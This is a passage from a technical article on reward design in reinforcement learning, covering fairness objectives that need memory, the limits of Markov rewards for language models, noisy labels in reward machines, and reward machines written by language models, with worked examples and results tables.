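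After each real step, their algorithm also learns from the rewards that other counts would have produced, a technique borrowed from reward machines. An agent trained this way was fairer than agents that stored the counts but learned only from real cases, and than one with a recurrent network. The same was true in a simulation of a bank that had to lend equally often to two groups while making a profit of at least 10%. All the agents made the required profit, so being fairer did not stop this agent from meeting the target.

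*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) reduces the memory by giving older events less weight. If every past doughnut loses a tenth of its weight at each step, no customer's total can exceed 10, however long the shop stays open. This bounds the memory but also changes the objective. After 22 steps, a doughnut counts for less than a tenth of its original weight, so an agent has little reason to make up for an old injustice. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer means by fairness.

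### Language models and the whole conversation

A reward model for a language model usually reads the entire conversation, including the answer it is scoring. If we treat the text so far as the state, exactly one sequence of words leads to each state. Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk aversion makes an exception for tree-shaped environments like this one, because the state identifies everything that has happened. Lack of memory therefore doesn't limit a Markov reward for goals that concern a single conversation. The reward can depend, for example, on whether an answer defines a term before using it or contradicts something from ten messages earlier.

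Averaging rewards still limits which goals a reward can express. When a user asks a model to flip a coin, the model should answer "heads" half the time. But the expected reward is a linear function of the probability of answering "heads", as it was for the robot choosing between a fast and a slow route, so it cannot peak at one half. The same problem affects any goal about how often a model should do something across many answers, such as a limit on the share of harmless requests it refuses. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. If both answers earn equal rewards, this penalty preserves the original model's odds, which may not be even.

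The reward model still puts every answer on a single scale, so it cannot rank honesty strictly above helpfulness for all policies or treat two answers as incomparable. If developers train it on the pooled judgements of several people, the majority's preferences may form a cycle, which no single scale can reproduce.

Memory becomes a problem again when the goal depends on information outside the text. Whether users are treated equally, for instance, depends on what each received in separate conversations. The same problem arises if the reward model scores each step of a long task without seeing the earlier ones.

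### What wrong labels do

Reward machines move part of the difficulty from the reward to the labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents that have a correct machine but unreliable labels. In its main example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. For each cell, it has only an estimated probability that the cell contains gold.

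The simplest approach treats the most likely label as true. One cell contains pyrite, but the robot thinks it has a 60% chance of containing gold. The robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

A more careful approach, which keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step, can also go wrong. Suppose the robot digs in a cell to which it assigns a 30% chance of containing gold. After one attempt, the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. If it digs there again, the update treats this as an independent chance, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten attempts it reaches 0.97. The true probability stays at 0.3 because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In the experiments, the robot learned to dig in the same cell repeatedly.

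Similar failures occurred in two environments with camera images. A simulated car that could see only forwards learned to reverse through red lights. It never saw the light as it entered the junction, and the simplest method could not represent its uncertainty about the violation. A cleaning robot that used the independent updates often stayed in the entrance hall of a house. At every step, it added a small chance that the kitchen was already clean, until its estimate that the kitchen was clean approached certainty.

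The best method predicted the machine state directly from the whole history, so it could learn that repeated readings of the same cell are not independent evidence. It did almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. But the predictor works only for the machine it was built for, whereas the same labelling function can serve many tasks, which is one of the main advantages of reward machines.

The agents in these experiments received true rewards during training, so the false labels affected only their beliefs about their progress. In the later *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues also remove the true rewards, and the agent computes its own rewards from the labels it has learned to assign. A false label therefore changes the objective too, as the mug does in the corridor.

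Even a very accurate detector can be unreliable for rare events. Suppose a coffee detector is right 99% of the time and 2 of the office's 108 squares have coffee machines. When the detector reports coffee on a randomly chosen square, the probability that there is any is

0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

Parac and colleagues give an example with this probability, in which the agent assigns a probability of 0.65 to having coffee after one detection. Their method rewards the agent for increases in the probability that it has completed the task. The method updates the agent's probabilities as if readings were independent, so it has the same weakness as the robot that keeps digging in one cell.

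### Inferring the machine from unreliable labels

False labels can also cause an algorithm that infers the machine from experience to learn the wrong one. Earlier algorithms infer a new machine whenever a run contradicts the current one, because a single contradiction proves the machine wrong if the labels are perfect. When labels are unreliable, the contradiction may come from a detector error, and an algorithm that fits every run adds states to account for these errors.

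Parac and colleagues instead look for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of runs it explains. For each recorded run, they sample several possible versions of what really happened and give more weight to versions that turn up more often. The algorithm looks for a new machine only when the current one assigns a low probability to the actual outcome of a run. In their experiments, agents with inferred machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones and better than agents with recurrent networks. However, the method requires knowing for certain whether each run ended in success, in failure or without a result.

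*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents an algorithm that infers the labels and the automaton together, using only rewards and observations, which were either coordinates or images. The agents generally did better than recurrent networks, especially on tasks that included something to avoid at all times. The experimenters gave the algorithm the number of different symbols in the task, which is often unknown in practice. Because the algorithm learns from rewards that the environment already gives correctly, it helps an agent understand an existing objective but does not help a designer who has yet to express one.

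### Machines written by language models

A designer can now describe a task in English and have a language model write the reward machine. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-4-31B both to write the machine and as the labelling function, which determines from images which propositions are true. They tested twelve tasks, such as "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order", and had the model write the machine for each task ten times.

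In 114 of the 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed. Such errors are relatively harmless because a program can detect them before anyone uses the machine, whereas a machine that runs but encodes the wrong task could go unnoticed. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines were correct. These descriptions were short and precise, so the error rate may well be higher for vague instructions.

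The labels were a bigger problem than the reward machines. The researchers isolated the effect of the labels by training agents with machines written by experts. The table gives the success rates for four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In the first column, the agent treats every label as correct. In the second, it keeps a probability for each machine state and uses knowledge about the environment, such as the fact that a locked drawer can't be opened.

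| Task | Labels treated as correct | Probabilities for machine states | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping probabilities removes almost all the effect of false labels in three of the tasks. The exception is the only task that requires the model to recognise a *closed* drawer and window, which it does least reliably. In a set of 3D collection tasks, success rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.93 with the model's labels and from 0.58 to 0.93 with true labels, so false labels did not cause most of the failures there.

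Small error rates matter because a reward machine's state carries errors forward to later steps. If a detector falsely reports an event in 2% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one false report exceeds one half after 35 steps. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues randomly flipped 2% of the labels in a simple grid, agents that treated labels as correct saw their success rates on the two hardest tasks fall to 55% and 70%. Agents that kept probabilities still succeeded 79% and 85% of the time. Calculating these probabilities requires first estimating the detector's error rates from correctly labelled runs.

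Even with imperfect labels, reward machines worked much better than having the model judge the whole task at once. Agents that had to visit three triangles in order succeeded every time with a reward machine, 14% of the time when the model judged whether the task was complete, and 31% of the time when it estimated progress.

A further test suggests that memory explains much of the difference. The researchers measured how well the model's progress estimates for "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" matched the true order of events, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The model received the images in random order, so it had no record of what the agent had already done, and it scored 0.54. It scored 0.88 when objects the agent had visited turned yellow, and 0.99 when it estimated progress on each stage separately. The yellow marks added the missing history to the image, as a reward machine adds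 it to the state.

### What the nearest Markov reward loses

When no Markov reward is exactly right, a designer might still settle for the closest one. There appears to be no general theorem on how much worse the agent's behaviour will then be, and the effect ranges from no loss to complete failure. In the "exclusive or" task, Alice can reward just one of the two acceptable policies, and an agent that finds the optimum will still behave acceptably. In the corridor, whichever Markov reward Alice chooses, a robot that maximises it using one fixed move per cell never delivers any coffee.

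A Markov reward can also be as close as possible to the right reward and still be useless. Under the reward machine for the corridor, every run has a return between 0 and 0.53. Suppose a Markov reward gives every run a return within e of the correct one. Skipping the coffee and repeating the round trip should both return 0, so the Markov reward gives each at most e. By the equation for the corridor, it then gives delivering at most e as well. Since delivering should return 0.53, e must be at least half of that, or about 0.27. A reward that gives every run a return of 0.27 achieves this minimum, but it makes all policies equally good, so the robot has no reason to deliver the coffee.

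Average errors can be just as misleading. On Early and colleagues' Key task, the memoryless model's mean squared error was only 0.011 for the reward at a single step, because most steps give no reward, but 7.76 for whole runs. They did not train agents on this model's rewards, so both figures measure how badly it predicts scores, not how badly an agent would behave. Measuring an agent's behavior requires a history-based reward to judge it by, and a designer who has one can usually train the agent on it directly, unless the memory it needs is too large.
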